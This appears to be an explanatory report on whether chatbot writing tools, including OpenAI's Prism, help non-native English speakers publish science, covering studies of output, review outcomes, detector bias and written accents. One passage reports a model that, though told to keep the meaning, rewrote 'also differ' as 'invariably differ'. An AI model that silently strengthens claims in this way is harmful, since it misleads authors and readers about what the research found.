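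Liu and colleagues also found that authors whose AI use grew more tended to increase their output slightly more. This evidence is weakened by their measure of AI use, which scored each author by the paper with the highest AI share. Someone who writes five papers has more chances of a high score than someone who writes one, so a link would appear even if AI had no effect on output. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* avoids that particular problem and found the largest output gains among authors with Asian names at Asian institutions.

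*Changes in Manuscript Length, Research Team Size, and International Collaboration* (2026) found that PLOS ONE papers by non-native English speakers grew 8.9% longer between 2022 and 2025, compared with 5.3% for papers by native speakers. The extra text may help readers if it is explanation that non-native speakers previously found too hard to write, but it may also be padding that reviewers have to read.

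*Does Scientific Writing Converge to U.S. English?* (Filimonovic, Rutzer and colleagues, 2025) tested more directly whether the English itself changed. The researchers studied 5.65 million papers from 2021 to 2024 with at least one author in a non-English-speaking country. They used a language model to convert each paper's title and abstract into a list of numbers, so that similar texts got similar lists. They then compared each paper with purely American papers from the same field and year. The average similarity was 0.82, where 1 means identical.

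The team counted a paper as AI-assisted if its title or abstract contained a word that chatbots favour, such as "delve", and the word's use in that field had at least quadrupled. Compared with other papers in the same journal and year, the AI-assisted papers had moved 0.15% closer to American writing by 2023 and 0.4% closer by 2024. The 2024 shift is only about a tenth of the standard deviation, a measure of how much papers typically vary.

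The result was much the same when the team compared the AI-assisted papers with American papers from 2021, which suggests that Americans' use of the same chatbot words was not the only reason the papers had moved closer. When the team required two chatbot words instead of one to count a paper as AI-assisted, the effect was smaller and appeared only in 2024.

The change was largest in teams from a single country, in countries whose languages are far from English, and in lower-impact journals. These authors probably had the least help with their English. The writing of international teams also changed more when they had no co-author in an English-speaking country. Authors seem to be using AI for some of the help they would otherwise get from a fluent colleague or a paid editor. But sounding slightly more American helps an author only if editors and reviewers then judge the paper more fairly.

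### Do editors and readers treat the papers better?

*LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (Feng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared LLM-assisted papers with others among 69,209 health informatics articles. The assisted papers were more likely to have a first author outside the English-speaking world. They appeared in journals with higher impact factors on average, and were cited no less over a fixed period after publication. This counts against the idea that readers ignore AI-assisted work. But every paper in the sample had already been published, so the study can't show whether AI helped anyone get a paper accepted.

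*Organization Science* has records of rejected papers, which help show whether using AI improves authors' chances in peer review. *More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the journal's heaviest users of AI were newcomers and teams based entirely at institutions in non-English-speaking countries. It found that these groups "do not benefit in the review process" from using AI and may do worse.

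*In defense of more and better AI* (Thiel, 2026) points to a more hopeful result in a footnote. When the journal's editors compared papers by the same author, those with a lot of AI text were no more likely to be rejected than those with little. Heavy users therefore seem to have done badly for reasons other than the AI text. But if AI had removed a large language barrier, the same authors should have done better on the papers with more AI text, and they didn't. The comparison leaves out authors who submitted only one kind of paper, so it could have missed a modest effect in either direction.

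Teams from non-English-speaking countries also got more desk rejections at *Organization Science*, whatever their AI score. Thiel, who is not a native speaker, suggests that the problem is often the structure of the argument. German and French academics may learn to structure arguments differently from the way editors at an American management journal expect, and a chatbot that only corrects their sentences doesn't change that structure. The journal's editors point out that these papers may also differ in topic, theory or methods.

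In *Generative AI in Publishing*, another editor, a panellist named Xie, said that careful authors were using AI to polish their presentation, which made their papers harder to reject at the first screening. More papers therefore went on to associate editors. The defenders wanted this help for honest authors, but the extra papers also take up reviewing time. In the invented journal described earlier, whether non-native speakers gained or lost depended on how many weak papers got the same polish.

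Better English also can't help against judgements based on an author's name or university. Times Higher Education's *Chinese authors far less likely to be published in top journals* (2026) reports on a study of submissions to elite journals, in which scholars who were based in China or had Chinese-sounding names struggled to get past editors. Hswen, another panellist in *Generative AI in Publishing*, warned that overwhelmed editors may rely more on authors and networks they already know. If AI-written submissions cause editors to do this, a young researcher in Dhaka could write better English and still have a smaller chance of publication than before.

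### When reviewers and detectors suspect a chatbot

AI tools can make a paper sound less foreign, but it may then sound like ChatGPT. *You Cannot Sound Like GPT* (2025), a study of computer science publishing by two members of Stanford's education school, found signs that bias against non-native speakers continues even when authors use AI to improve their English. Stanford HAI reports on the research in *How Language Bias Persists in Scientific Publishing Despite AI Tools* (2025).

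Some reviewers are confident that they can recognise a chatbot's prose. In *Editors Should Reject Bad AI-Written Academic Articles Because They’re Bad*, Munger (2026) describes being sent three papers in two months that seemed largely or substantially AI-generated. Munger's answer to how anyone could know is "Come on." The authors had disclosed too little or nothing, and the editors declined to act. Munger may well be right about all three, but reviewers rarely learn when they have guessed wrong. Rejecting papers for being bad, as Munger's title proposes, is fair to a non-native speaker with good results, but rejecting them for sounding like a chatbot is unfair and would fall hardest on countries where more authors use one.

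Few authors disclose their use of AI. *Patterns and Purposes* (Xu, 2025) found declarations in only 168 of 8,859 articles, or 1.9%. An honest author who discloses that a chatbot corrected her English therefore risks looking unusual, even if most of her competitors used one too.

Early AI detectors made the problem worse. Filimonovic and colleagues cite a 2023 study that found detectors disproportionately flagged non-native speakers' writing as AI-generated, and they advise against using detectors to evaluate papers. The Brighter Side of News' *AI has a hidden bias against non-native English authors, study finds* describes a later study with a similar result. The detectors in that study also labelled many texts as entirely AI-generated when people had written them and used AI only to improve them.

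Newer detectors make far fewer mistakes. An independent test cited by Gartenberg and colleagues supports Pangram's reported false-alarm rate of under one in 1,000. That rate is an average, so the rate for non-native speakers could be higher. If they wrote half of the test texts and every false alarm involved their writing, their rate would still be below two in 1,000. If they wrote only a tenth, it could be nearly one in 100, which would be serious at a conference with tens of thousands of papers.

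But even a perfect detector can lead to unfair decisions. If a Korean researcher writes a paper in Korean and has a chatbot translate it, a detector would be correct to label the English text AI-generated. Under a rule like the one for NeurIPS position papers, the translation alone could get her paper rejected.

AI reviewers may be less prejudiced than human ones against foreign-sounding English. For *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 ICLR 2026 submissions in several styles, including imitations of native and non-native academic English, while trying to keep the content the same. Six other models reviewed the native and non-native versions, and none showed a significant preference. GPT-5.5, for example, gave both versions an average of 3.6 out of 10. It could tell them apart, because when the researchers told it to put substantial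 weight on writing style, it preferred the native version 6.8 times as often as the non-native one.

The non-native versions were grammatical, so the experiment doesn't show how AI reviewers treat real mistakes. It also found a strong preference for confident wording. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the confident version higher for 40% of papers and the cautious version higher for 6%. For 21% of papers, only the confident version scored high enough for acceptance. Macharla Vasu and colleagues cite older research showing that native and non-native writers express certainty differently. So a non-native speaker who hedges too much could lose marks from an AI reviewer even if her grammar is perfect.

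### Errors and accents

An author who can't write a sentence in English may also have trouble noticing that a chatbot has changed its meaning. A demonstration in *Style over Substance?* contains an example. The original passage says that papers in different styles "also differ" in content and quality. The model was told not to change the scientific meaning, but its confident rewrite says that they "invariably differ", which is a stronger claim. In a medical paper, a similar change could turn a possible benefit into a certain one.

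Prism's Keep and Undo buttons helped only authors who could tell whether an edit had changed their meaning. Authors who can't tell could have a different chatbot translate the edited passage back into their own language, so they can check its claims. This takes extra time, and the translation can introduce errors of its own.

Some researchers also worry about losing their own style. The Scholarly Kitchen's guest author, a managing editor, warned that language tools can "blur our voice". In *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, Utami and Sasano (2026) tested whether a computer could still tell an author's first language from an abstract. They trained models on eight groups, including British and American English, and tested them on papers about language technology from three periods.

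Their better model was right 73% of the time for papers from 2015 or earlier, 65% for 2016 to 2022, and 63% for 2023 to 2025. Random guessing would get 12.5%. Most of the decline happened before ChatGPT, around the time Google's translations became much more fluent, and the later drop was small enough to be due to chance. With only 50 papers per language in each period, the test could easily miss a modest change.

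Chatbots can speed up the loss of a written accent when authors let them rewrite their text. After GPT-4o rewrote the oldest abstracts, the same model's score fell from 0.73 to 0.46, where 1 is perfect. The rewriting also removed British authors' accent, and the model tended to mistake them for Americans. Whether this is a loss depends on the author. A chemist may be happy to sound like everyone else if reviewers then stop complaining about her English, but a philosopher may value an unusual sentence.

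### What Prism added

Ordinary chatbots could already correct English. Prism's narrower contribution, besides being free, was to edit the paper in place, which matters most when the text is full of equations. Someone who pastes such a paragraph into a chatbot has to check that the LaTeX commands are still intact after copying it in and back out. With Prism, a mathematician in Bolivia could correct the prose around a formula and see the finished page immediately.

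Prism was much less useful to the researchers in the best studies of language barriers, the ecologists Amano surveyed and the biomedical researchers in Liu's data. They mostly write in Word, and moving a paper into LaTeX to correct its grammar would be more trouble than pasting it into a chatbot. Prism suited mathematicians better, but their papers often contain less prose than ecology papers, so they may have less English to correct.

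Location also limited access. OpenAI has long left Hong Kong, mainland China, Russia and Iran off the list of places where it offers ChatGPT, and all four have many researchers who write in English as a second language.

Chinese researchers evidently found alternatives to OpenAI's tools. In Liu and colleagues' figures, AI text grew almost three times as much in China as in the Netherlands, although OpenAI didn't serve China. Utami and Sasano found that Chinese authors' abstracts remained about as recognisable as before, and they speculate that this is because those authors use Chinese models, which may edit English differently. If so, a large group of non-native speakers got help with their English without Prism.

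The people most likely to miss Prism are those who write in LaTeX, live where OpenAI operates and can't afford a subscription. After it closes, they can apply for OpenAI's free ChatGPT places for researchers or go back to pasting in one paragraph of their papers at a time.
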